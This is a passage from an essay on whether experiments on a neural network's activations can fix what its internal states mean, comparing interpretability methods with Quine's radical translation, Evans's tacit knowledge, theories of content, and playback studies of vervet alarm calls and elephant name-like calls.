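Lewis had a different answer to Putnam. Most things a word could in principle refer to are arbitrary collections, such as the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few are much more natural, with boundaries that correspond to real similarities and differences in the world. Lewis thought that words refer to relatively natural things unless there is good reason for them not to. This rules out interpretations on which words refer to the universe apart from Fido,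 or to cats that turn into cherries.

Putnam objected that a proposal such as "words refer to natural things" is just more theory, because it consists of words that can themselves be reinterpreted. Lewis replied that words must actually refer to natural things, whatever anybody says about it, and that an interpretation doesn't meet this constraint merely by making his sentence about naturalness come out true. Lewis's reply seems right, and it would apply equally to activations.

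However, naturalness can't break a tie between two equally natural readings. "Both detectors sense smoke" is as natural a reading as "neither does". Lewis accepted that some such ties would occur, and thought them harmless compared with the wholesale confusion Putnam described. Networks may also represent properties that aren't natural, because training rewards whatever helps with the task, and such properties may help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports a similar objection from the philosopher William Demopoulos, who pointed out that scientific theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural.

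If Lewis is right, a state could have a definite content without anyone having labelled it, and in that sense it would need no anchor. But to find out what that content is, a researcher would still have to know which properties are natural, and she would have learned that from the world, not from the network.

### Inputs and outputs that people already understand

In practice, researchers usually know something about a network before they study it. They know that its inputs are photographs or sentences, and they can describe an internal state by its relation to things they already understand.

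Lewis explains how new words can get their meanings from descriptions. If a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, "Jack the Ripper" comes to refer to whoever did them. The detective can also introduce two names at once by describing what Jack did, what Jill did and how they were related. Similarly, once we know that a 1 means smoke, we can describe h2 as the state that is 1 when both detectors sense smoke, and describe the rest of the network in similar terms.

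Knowing what the output stands for may not be enough to determine what the other parts stand for. Exclusive-or gives the same output if both inputs are reversed, because two detectors that disagree about smoke also disagree about clear air. Someone could therefore know that an output of 1 means "the detectors disagree" without knowing whether h2 means "both" or "neither". If she also knows that the detectors are of the same type, one fact about one detector is enough to tell, just as one sound value could settle a whole row of Ventris's grid.

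According to a well-known argument, understanding a network's inputs and outputs doesn't help determine what the parts between them stand for. The argument concerns scientific theories, which use some words for things we can observe and others for things we can't. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, we can replace the words for unobservable things with "there are some things such that". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out that the resulting claim is true whenever the theory is consistent, its observable predictions are right and there are enough things in the world. This is Newman's objection with the observable part held fixed.

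The argument has less force for networks, because researchers can observe the parts between input and output. A researcher who says that a neuron is 1 when both detectors sense smoke is talking about a particular neuron, which she can read and reset, and not just claiming that something fitting that description exists.

A more serious limit is that several descriptions can fit the same neuron. When the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, "both inputs are 1", "the product of the inputs" and "the smaller input" always match. An experimenter could set the inputs to 2 and 3, which makes h2 equal to 4, while the product is 6 and the smaller input is 2. This rules out the product and the smaller input as general formulas for h2. But if the detectors never send a 2 or a 3, it is debatable whether this test bears on what h2 stands for.

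Descriptions in terms of the inputs can also be too long to be useful. A feature deep inside an image network depends on many thousands of pixel values, and a full account of that dependence wouldn't contain the word "dog". Researchers rely on this reply most. They use the network's inputs and outputs, which are often easy to interpret, to work out what the parts in between stand for. How much this helps depends on how well people understand those inputs and outputs.

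### Structures that match in only one way

The last reply is that a sufficiently irregular structure may fit a known one in only one way. Suppose four people form a ring in which each is friends with the two beside them. Two such rings can be matched in eight ways, because a person in the first ring can be paired with any of the four in the second, and the rest can then be paired in either direction. If one person in each ring has an extra friend outside it, only two matches remain, and further irregularities could leave only one.

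Similarly, in a network that only adds, 2 could stand for 4, 3 for 6, and 5 for 10, and every sum would still be right. This reading fails if the network also multiplies with the same states, because 2 × 3 = 6 would then mean 4 × 6 = 12. Logic circuits always have a second reading, but less symmetrical systems may not.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this idea so far. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models produce lists with no obvious resemblance, even for the same passage. Jha and colleagues asked whether someone who stole a database of embeddings, without the texts or the model that made them, could translate them into the embeddings of a model she does have.

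A network called vec2vec was trained to translate between the embeddings of two models, using a million embeddings from each, with no text in common. It had no correct translations to learn from, so the training relied on indirect checks. A second network was trained to distinguish translations from genuine embeddings, and vec2vec was trained to produce translations that the second network misclassified. An embedding translated there and back also had to end up close to the original, and embeddings that were similar before translation had to be similar afterwards. Without this last requirement, accuracy on one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

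The tests used 8,192 texts at a time and counted a translation as correct if the nearest genuine embedding was that of the same text. For models built on different underlying networks, vec2vec was correct 82% to 100% of the time. Standard matching methods scored about zero on these pairs, even though they used embeddings of the same texts from both models. The average similarity between a translation and its target reached 0.92 for the best pair, where 1 is a perfect match. For some pairs, text reconstructed from the translations revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails, as rated by a language model.

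This is impressive, and closer to deciphering a script without a bilingual text than anything Ventris had to work with. But the match is less secure than these figures suggest:

- It takes a lot of data. With 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model, accuracy on one pair was 1%, compared with 81% for 50,000.
- Training often fails. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, whereas 14 of 15 did between related ones. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Someone with no matched texts would have to find another way to recognise a good run.
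- It depends on the subject matter. After training on text from Wikipedia, accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 60% for models built on different networks.
- It sometimes fails with CLIP, a model trained on both text and images. For one pair, the right text came 3,233rd on average out of 8,192, not far from the 4,096th place expected from guessing.

Jha and colleagues explicitly assume that the thief knows the stolen embeddings come from text, knows what language the text is in, and can run a second model on any passage she likes. The second model is her anchor, as Hebrew was for deciphering Ugaritic. If she couldn't put text into either model, the same method would only let her translate between two sets of embeddings she couldn't read. Removing the need for paired examples is a real achievement, but the method still depends on a related model whose inputs she knows.

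Vec2vec also did not use interventions on the unknown model. It relied only on similarities between embeddings, so interventions that revealed more structure might make a match easier to find or less likely to be wrong.

A match between text and pictures would be more valuable than one between two kinds of text embedding, because it would connect words to something other than words. Some researchers expect such a match to emerge. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks' activations converge on a shared representation of reality as the networks improve, whatever kind of data they learned from. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of this for one family of training methods. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and the training examples pair up the same states of that world, the learned representations are the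 same up to a rotation. That rotation still has to be found, and text and photographs only partly meet the conditions.

There is evidence that people can match quite different systems without paired examples. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews methods that align English words with Finnish ones, and spoken words with written ones, although the speech methods do worse than those that use pairs. Words and pictures are harder to match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested whether items that are close neighbours in a language model are also close neighbours in a vision model. Agreement dropped as the researchers added more items, while agreement between models of the same kind was much more stable. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that better language models still resemble vision models more closely than weaker ones do if the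 captions are clean and informative. The resemblance remains well below that between two models of the same kind.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that this gap comes from the data and that larger models won't close it. If they are right, the structure of language doesn't match the structure of what we see closely enough to map one onto the other by matching structure alone. A few captioned pictures would then help, however much structure the researcher already knew.

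## Questioning speakers and playing back calls

A linguist studying a language that no outsider speaks can collect something like captioned pictures by pointing at things and writing down what people say. Unlike an epigrapher, she can also choose a scene, show it to a speaker and ask about it. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked how far this would get her without an interpreter or a related language. He concluded that even if she could ask as many questions as she liked, very different translations would still fit all the answers.

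### Asking about rabbits

In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess at the translation. She will have trouble getting much further if she only listens. Suppose three of the speaker's sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". He volunteers them one at a time, so her notes will never show that he would also have agreed to "Animal" when he happened to say "Rabbit". To find that out, she has to ask him. This is a good argument for preferring experiments to records, though Quine is better known for arguing that experiments aren't enough to settle what a word means.

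Before she can learn anything from a speaker's answers, she has to recognise yes and no. If she often hears "Evet" and "Yok" in reply to her questions, she can repeat the speaker's own statements back to him and note which word he answers with. She can also try both words in reply to his remarks and see which leaves him calmer.

By Quine's test, a word means "and" if people accept the combined sentence exactly when they accept both parts. It means "or" if they reject the combined sentence exactly when they reject both parts. A linguist who guessed yes and no the wrong way round would therefore translate "and" as "or", and "Gavagai" as "No rabbit". The exclusive-or network had the same ambiguity, because exchanging true and false turned one gate into the other. The linguist can resolve it because she already knows, from outside this language, how people behave when somebody agrees with them.

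Quine defined exactly what questioning can reveal. A stimulation is everything that reaches the speaker's senses over some short period, such as a changing pattern of light on his eyes. A stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S, for one speaker at one time, if there is some other stimulation σ′ for which the following would happen:

1. He receives σ′, the linguist asks S, and he says no.
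2. He receives σ, she asks S again, and he says yes.

The answer has to change to show that σ made the difference. Someone who believes a friend is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever he is looking at, so she learns nothing about the scene from his yes. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way with yes and no exchanged, and the stimulus meaning of S is the two together. It covers stimulations nobody will ever produce, so it amounts to the results of every possible experiment of this kind.

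The definition refers to stimulations because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. Even under this definition, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" may not match perfectly. Local people might know of a fly that follows rabbits, and say yes when they see the fly and a vague movement in the grass. One could count this as part of what "Gavagai" means or as something the speakers know about rabbits. Quine thought that if everyone in the community knew about the fly, no experiment could decide between these descriptions.

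### Two manuals that fit every answer

Even if the match were perfect, the linguist wouldn't know what "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and she can't point at one of the three without pointing at the others.

Quine thought a linguist could not settle what "gavagai" means by pointing to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he thought this begged the question, because the linguist has to use some phrase for "is the same as", which a rival could translate as "is part of the same rabbit as".

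| She points to | Answer | If "gavagai" means "rabbit" | If it means "undetached rabbit part" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ear and a foot of one rabbit | Yes | They are the same rabbit | They are parts of the same rabbit |
| The ears of two rabbits | No | They are different rabbits | They are parts of different rabbits |

Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of this objection. For example, a brown rabbit with one white foot has a white part, so on the second translation the speaker should agree that there is a white gavagai. If he refuses, the rival can translate his word for "white" as "belonging to a white rabbit". Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine by arguing that some such adjustment is always available, however unnatural it looks.

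They may be right, but nobody has written two such manuals for a whole language by ordinary fieldwork. Quine admitted that he had no real example, because producing one would mean doing an entire translation project twice. Proxy functions generate some rival manuals mechanically, by reinterpreting every word at once. But Quine also claimed that whole sentences could have translations that differ in whether they are true, and he based this stronger claim on general considerations about theories and evidence. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right for the linguist to discover.

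*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares Quine's linguist with an image classifier that learned to label snow as "wolf" because every wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow. This problem seems much easier than Quine's, because we can show the classifier a wolf on grass or a snowy field with no wolf to see which it responds to, but we can't show a speaker an undetached rabbit part without a rabbit. Many ambiguities in feature labels are like the one between wolves and snow, and better experiments will resolve them.

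### Chomsky and Davidson

Noam Chomsky thought Quine had rediscovered an ordinary fact about science, that every theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about electrons. According to *Noam Chomsky* (Hornstein, 1998), Chomsky also objected that Quine's thesis depended on the unsupported view that people learn language through conditioning and a few inborn standards of similarity. If children start with much richer expectations, facts about their minds may favour one translation over the others.

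Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Once we accept a theory of the physical world, we take it to fix the facts about electrons, but he thought that even all the physical facts would leave us free to choose between translations. His reply is convincing only if the relevant physical facts don't determine which translation is right, and he counted only people's dispositions to speak as relevant. Chomsky's objection therefore suggests looking for other evidence inside the speaker.

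Chomsky's point is harder to apply to other systems. It is reasonable to assume that a stranger thinks in terms of rabbits because he is human and humans generally do, but that assumption doesn't automatically extend to a neural network or even to a monkey.

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, made such assumptions part of the method. His interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true, but not what the sentences mean or what the speaker believes. If she knew what "Es regnet" meant, she could tell what a man who holds it true believes, and if she knew what he believed, she could work out what it meant. To get started, she assumes that he mostly believes sensible things about his surroundings. When he keeps saying "Es regnet" in the rain, she takes him to believe that it is raining and translates the sentence as "It is raining."

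This is the principle of charity. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas write in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson later divided it into two principles. One requires the speaker's beliefs to be largely true, and the other requires them to be largely rational. Davidson also replaced Quine's stimulations with the objects and events that speaker and interpreter can both observe. Rain and rabbits are therefore part of the interpretation from the start, as famine was for Arora's spy.

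Charity doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" might mean green and be right, or mean blue and be wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either interpretation, as one can choose between Fahrenheit and centigrade. The comparison is imperfect, because the two interpretations disagree about whether the speaker has made a mistake, while the same temperature expressed in Fahrenheit and in centigrade involves no disagreement.

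### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Quine considered looking inside the speaker's head and decided against it. He wanted to study the usage that people share, and each person's nerves might be arranged differently. But if we want to know how a particular speaker's language works, we should look at how that speaker's nerves are arranged.

Gareth Evans's paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) shows what we might learn. He described a language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. Fa means that John is bald, Ga that John is happy, and Fb that Harry is bald. Someone could know this language through:

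- 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence
- 21 axioms, of which ten say what the names refer to, ten say what the predicates mean, and one says how a predicate and a name combine.

A speaker who knows all the sentences will give the same answers whichever set of axioms he uses, so we can't find out which set it is just by asking him what the sentences mean. Evans proposed that each axiom should correspond to a separate disposition in the speaker. Heal (1994) describes the general idea as requiring a separate inner element for each proposition, with the causal relations among elements matching the logical relations in the theory. This is close to causal abstraction. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, notes that the states involved are presumably states of the nervous system.

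Now the two theories make different predictions. If the speaker has 21 separate states and loses the one for "a", he will stop understanding all ten sentences about John. If he has 100 states and loses one, he will stop understanding only one sentence. He could lose the same ten sentences by losing ten separate states, but this would be a remarkable coincidence. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of 100, and only 20 of them consist of all the sentences with one name or one predicate. Learning also provides evidence, because someone who knows the predicates separately can hear a new name in one sentence and understand it in nine others.

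Evans's proposal needed revising, because damage is often not random. The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and the other along its column. If a supply line fails, he loses ten sentences with the same name, as he would if he had a single state for that name, even though the line has nothing to do with the information in the cells.

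Davies suggested looking at how speakers revise what they know as well as at what they lose. A researcher with full access could do something similar by patching. If the speaker has one state for "a", replacing it with the state for "b" should turn all ten sentences about John into sentences about Harry, whereas exchanging the nutrients in two healthy rows would change nothing. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) questions whether attending to revision solves the problem, since someone might invent a similar counterexample for that test. That is possible, but the mechanism would have to change the contents of ten cells together in the right way, which would make it much harder to say that the mechanism had nothing to do with the name.

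Access to a speaker's internal states can show how his knowledge is organised, even where ordinary questions can't, but it doesn't show that "a" refers to John. Evans was comparing two sets of axioms that already agreed about what every sentence meant. If John and Harry were exchanged throughout, losing the state for "a" would still leave the speaker unable to understand ten sentences. We would find out which man the name refers to by looking at whom the speaker greets with it, or who introduced him to it.

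*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a related objection by Wright, that the matching causal structure might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the form of sentences, with facts about reference added afterwards. Alexander Miller replied that if we require a theory to give the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, whatever it says about causes. This is a fair reply about what to call the theory, but the meanings still have to come from that requirement, which we can't get by damaging the speaker's internal states.

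Evans was careful not to attribute too much to the speaker. A rat that has been sick after eating some food will avoid it, and we may say that it believes the food is poisonous. A person with this belief might avoid the food, keep it from his family, or take small doses to build up resistance. He can use the belief for many purposes, but the rat's state serves only to make it avoid the food. Evans thought tacit knowledge of an axiom was more like the rat's state, because it is used only in speaking and understanding. He wrote that the concepts in the axiom are "not concepts we need to suppose the subject to possess"; they belong to the theorist who describes the state.

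Researchers could also use interventions to test whether a state affects one task or many, which would help them judge whether it counts as a belief. But even if the state affects many tasks, it might still be unclear what the belief is about.

### Playing alarm calls to vervet monkeys

Biologists can play vervet monkeys' calls back to them, though they can't ask the monkeys what the calls mean. In the 1960s Thomas Struhsaker reported that vervets at Amboseli, in Kenya, had different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and escaped from each predator in a different way. This suggested that the calls had different meanings, but a monkey that ran up a tree might have been responding to the call, the leopard or other monkeys running, since the three nearly always occurred together.

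Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler separated the effect of an alarm call from the effect of the predator in *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980). They recorded alarms that vervets gave to real predators, hid a loudspeaker near a group, and played the recordings when no predator was around. They filmed the monkeys before and after each call. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into trees after a leopard alarm, look up after an eagle alarm, and look down at the ground around them after a snake alarm. Changing a call's length or loudness made little difference to the kind of response.

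Playback therefore showed that the sound was enough to produce the right kind of response, without a predator or a frightened companion in view. The reasoning is the same as in activation patching. The experiment was also evidence against the idea that the calls expressed only different degrees of fear, since louder alarms didn't change the kind of response.

The labels for the calls came from earlier observation, not from the experiment. Struhsaker and others had already watched monkeys give a particular call when they saw a leopard, and they knew what leopards were and how they hunted. Someone who heard only the recordings and saw only the responses could still use what she knew about trees and danger to work out that one call had to do with a danger that trees protect against. To learn that the danger was leopards, she would need to see what prompted the calls.

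Later work has also complicated the view that vervets have three distinct alarm words. Tabitha Price and colleagues reanalysed vervet calls in *Vervets Revisited* (2015) and found that the monkeys also used calls resembling some of their predator alarms in aggressive encounters with one another. In a 2019 study, Franziska Wegdell and colleagues flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, in Senegal. The monkeys gave calls much like the vervets' eagle alarms, and after very little experience they scanned the sky when they heard a recording of the drone. Perhaps the calls are fairly general, and listeners infer most of the meaning by combining them with whatever else they know.

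### "Leopard" or "climb a tree"

Even if a call is specific, it has two obvious translations. It could be descriptive and mean something like "there's a leopard", or directive and mean "climb a tree". Either would explain why monkeys run into trees when they hear it, so the original result doesn't show which is right.

A vervet's response to an alarm call depends partly on where it is. A vervet already in a tree may climb higher after a leopard alarm and leave the tree after an eagle alarm, while one on the ground may go into bushes after an eagle alarm. This makes a simple order such as "climb a tree" less plausible as a call's meaning. The directive reading is still possible if the order is more general, like "take cover", which a monkey can follow differently in different places.

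Vervets make a "wrr" when they notice a neighbouring group and a "chutter" when the encounter becomes aggressive. In a 1988 study, Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one animal's wrrs when no other group was nearby, until listeners took little notice. The listeners then largely ignored the same animal's chutters too, although the two calls sound quite different, but they still responded to another animal's chutters. But false leopard alarms didn't make them ignore the same animal's eagle alarms. The listeners seemed to have learned that an individual was unreliable about a particular subject.

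The most direct evidence comes from Diana monkeys in the Ivory Coast. In *Conceptual Semantics in a Nonhuman Primate* (1999), Klaus Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth played females a male's alarm call, waited five minutes and then played the sound of a predator. Females normally call a lot when they hear an eagle's shriek. They called much less if the earlier alarm had been for an eagle, but not if it had been for a leopard. They can't just have become used to a sound, because the alarm and the shriek sound nothing alike. It seems they called less because the alarm had already led them to expect an eagle.

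If a call produced only an urge to take cover, it would be hard to explain why it made a particular predator less surprising five minutes later. Toshitaka Suzuki found something similar in Japanese tits in 2018. Birds that heard a snake alarm were more likely to approach a stick that he moved like a snake, but not when they heard other calls or when the stick moved in some other way. In both studies the experimenters found a consequence that followed naturally from one reading of the call but not the other.

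A defender of the directive reading could say that the call means "prepare for an eagle", but that order mentions the eagle, so it differs much less from the descriptive reading. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that the simplest signals describe and direct at once, and that only more complicated creatures separate the two. If she is right, "there's a leopard" and "climb a tree" are both partial translations, and playback cannot identify one as the correct reading.

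These experiments narrow down what a call means, but several descriptions of its subject still fit most of the results, such as "leopard", "large spotted cat" and "the sort of animal that attacks from the ground". Researchers could distinguish some of these by using models or unfamiliar animals. No playback will distinguish "leopard" from "undetached leopard part". Most biologists sensibly ignore the second possibility, for much the same reason that Quine's linguist would write "rabbit" in her dictionary.

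### Elephant names

*African Elephants Address One Another with Individually Specific Name-Like Calls* (Michael Pardo, George Wittemyer and colleagues, 2024) bears more directly on whom a name refers to. The researchers analysed 469 low rumbles that 101 elephants had directed at 117 others. A statistical model trained on the rumbles identified the intended recipient 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% when given meaningless data as a control.

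They then played recordings to 17 wild elephants. Each heard one rumble that a companion had originally addressed to it and one that the same companion had addressed to another elephant. The elephants were quicker to approach the loudspeaker and to reply when the call had been addressed to them. Recognising the caller's voice can't explain the difference, because both recordings came from the same caller.

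In Evans's language, no amount of damage to the speaker could show who "a" was. In the elephant study, the elephant that a call is supposed to name is a convenient source of outside evidence, because it can hear the call and respond. The researchers also knew the animals individually and had noted whom each caller seemed to be addressing. Without those records, they could not have trained the model or chosen the right recording for each elephant.

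The evidence that elephants use names is limited. The 27.5% success rate is well above chance but leaves most calls unidentified, and 17 animals is a small sample. The researchers couldn't isolate the part of a rumble that served as the name, or clearly establish that different elephants use the same name for the same individual. If each caller has its own sound for each companion, the calls might be closer to private nicknames, or they might reflect the relationship between the two animals, such as that between a mother and one of her calves.

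A rumble might pick out an elephant as a name does, or it might only prompt that elephant to come or reply. An experimenter could investigate by playing the call to a third elephant while the one supposedly named was out of sight, and seeing whether the listener looked for her. This would be good evidence that the sound directs other elephants' attention to a particular individual. But to recognise a positive result, the experimenter would already have to know which elephant the listener was looking for.

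## Theories on which a state has content without anyone labelling it

Vervets were running into trees at the sound of a leopard alarm long before Struhsaker noted which call went with which predator, so if the call meant anything, it did so before any biologist interpreted it. The case against experiments is compatible with this. It depends only on the claim that a state may already mean something, but people need concepts of their own to find out what it means, or to say it. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that a state means nothing until somebody applies a concept to it.

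Several well-known philosophical theories imply that the claim about meaning is false. They try to explain why an internal state has a particular content, whether or not anyone is studying it. The word "feature" tends to obscure this question. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, researchers use it both for a direction in activation space and for the property the direction is supposed to represent. Philosophers call the direction a vehicle, to distinguish it from its content.

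### Information, function and success

Fred Dretske's theory starts from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein explain his definition in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* A state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state, is 1, provided certain background conditions hold. Under this definition, a state can't carry false information, since nothing can carry the information that there is a fire when there isn't one. To allow for error, Dretske held that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the system's learning period, and misrepresents if something else triggers it later.

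Ruth Millikan's theory explains content by function instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories of this type make content depend at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use a state. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this distinction to monkeys' alarm calls, where the listeners are the consumers and their behaviour determines the content. A call is true when their response would help them survive. The call could mean "leopard" even if most leopard alarms were false, as long as climbing a tree saved enough monkeys when the alarm was true.

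Nicholas Shea combines elements of both. On his theory, internal states have content when they have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and interact in an internal process that helps the system perform a task. The task has to be something that the system does reliably and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised, so an observer doesn't get to choose it. The content of a state then helps explain why the system succeeds.

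Suppose an engineer trains the exclusive-or network to call a technician when two smoke detectors disagree, and each detector sends a 1 when it senses smoke. Patching couldn't determine whether h2 means "both" or "neither", but all three theories favour "both". h2 is 1 only when both detectors sense smoke, which is the relation that matters in Dretske's theory. Training kept h2 because it cancelled the call in those cases, when nobody needed a technician. The connection between h2 and smoke at both detectors also helps explain why the network does its job. If each detector instead sent a 1 when it sensed no smoke, h2 would mean "neither" in an identical network.

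So on these theories h2 has content without a label, but no experiment confined to the network could reveal all of that content. Experiments provide part of the evidence:

| Theory | Experiments that help | Facts that changing activations won't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Vary the inputs and record when the state changes | What in the world went with those inputs during learning |
| Millikan | Ablate the state to see what it contributes | Which of its effects training rewarded, and in what circumstances |
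| Shea | Patch the states to trace the internal process, and ablate them to see whether the task fails | Which task learning stabilised, and how the states were related to the world |

A researcher could also intervene by retraining the network on altered data and seeing whether h2 still develops. This is probably the best way to test a claim about function, but she would have to know what the data were about to alter them in a relevant way.

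Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can satisfy theories of all these kinds. A causal chain links cats to a model's activations, because cats cause people to write about cats and that text causes the activations. Training also resembles natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce errors. Changes to weights are not random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this difference matters, since selection and training both establish what counts as working properly.

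Even all the relevant facts may fit more than one account of a state's content. A frog has a state that makes it snap at passing flies, and its content could be "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", because these nearly always came together where frogs evolved. The frog would probably also snap at an airgun pellet flicked past it. If the state means "small dark moving thing", it was accurate and the frog was unlucky, but if it means "food", it was wrong. The experiment shows what triggers the state, but it doesn't decide between these readings, because people who hold either one would have predicted the result.

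Theories that appeal to history also have the odd consequence that if a computer happened to produce the weights of a trained network at random, the copy's states would have no content at first, although every experiment on them would come out the same as on the original. Shea accepts this about systems that arise by chance. Frances Egan raises a more worrying objection for him, arguing that his account has a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised. If she is right, content depends partly on what theorists want to explain, so human interests help determine both what a state means and how people find out.

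### Harding's tests for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) worked out how to test a language model for each of the three conditions that Millière and Buckner summarise (information, use and possible error). She offers the conditions as components that different theories can share.

Her test for information uses a probe for some property of the input. The amount of information is

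I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half of the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about number.

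A state can easily carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. They don't trust correct answers on their own either, since a model may have seen the test questions during training. They favour interventions because these can show whether a network relies on the information a probe has found.

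Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property by ablating that information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use it, so the ablation has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The information counts as used only if the output then gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it was using the information that the subject is singular, the ablation should move both towards 50%. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time, the ablation has probably damaged something else.

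To test for error, the researcher corrects a state and sees whether the output improves. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the hypothesis is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping other properties fixed. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, this is evidence that the original state misrepresented the word.

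This partly fills a gap in the argument for experiments, which was that measurements within a network don't obviously show what a state is wrong about. Ordinary patching is less suitable because the researcher has to assume that the network represented the other input correctly. Harding's test avoids that assumption, but only because the researcher already knows that "waltzes" is a noun here.

Harding also has to decide which other properties to hold steady. She accepts that nobody can train a probe for every property, and suggests getting candidates from experts or by asking the model. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them, she thinks there may be no fact of the matter about which one the network represents. She stipulates the task so that she doesn't have to settle whether a model has tasks independently of human interpretation.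 *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a state represents much less general. Even if that is a fair objection to the definition, the tests could still help show that a proposed label is wrong.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal. Philosophers call states such as beliefs and goals propositional attitudes.

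Chalmers proposes a long-term aim he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a particular queen move will achieve it. He also allows for attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

Chalmers's account of how to get from mechanisms to attitudes builds on Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson had allowed his interpreter only behaviour. For a neural network, Chalmers starts from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. With a complete theory of content, one could work out which attitudes follow from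 these facts. Nobody has a complete theory, but Chalmers thinks most existing theories rely on information, use or both. Theories based on information seem to work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts like addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often fail to single out one content. Chalmers thinks a theory of content should allow for the possibility of error, but he does not think that possibility helps determine the content.

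Existing methods are still far from producing a thought log. In one experiment, researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that it generated text stating that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The edited model also generated related text, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which we would expect it to do if the edit had changed a belief about where the tower is. Probes have a different limitation. To train one, researchers have to know which propositions are true in the training examples, which is easy for an artificial world with a few people and places but much harder for the real one.

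On the most popular theories, content also depends on the environment. In Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Someone there could be just like one of us internally, but her word "water" would refer to the other liquid. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment when those facts are available, and otherwise relying on "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. For narrow content, the log could contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

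Narrow content would often be enough to predict what a system will do, but it still needs an anchor, because someone has to get from the activations to "clear" and "liquid". For h2, the narrow content would presumably be something like "both inputs are 1", which doesn't mention smoke and would be the same with either type of detector.

### Behaviour in varied settings

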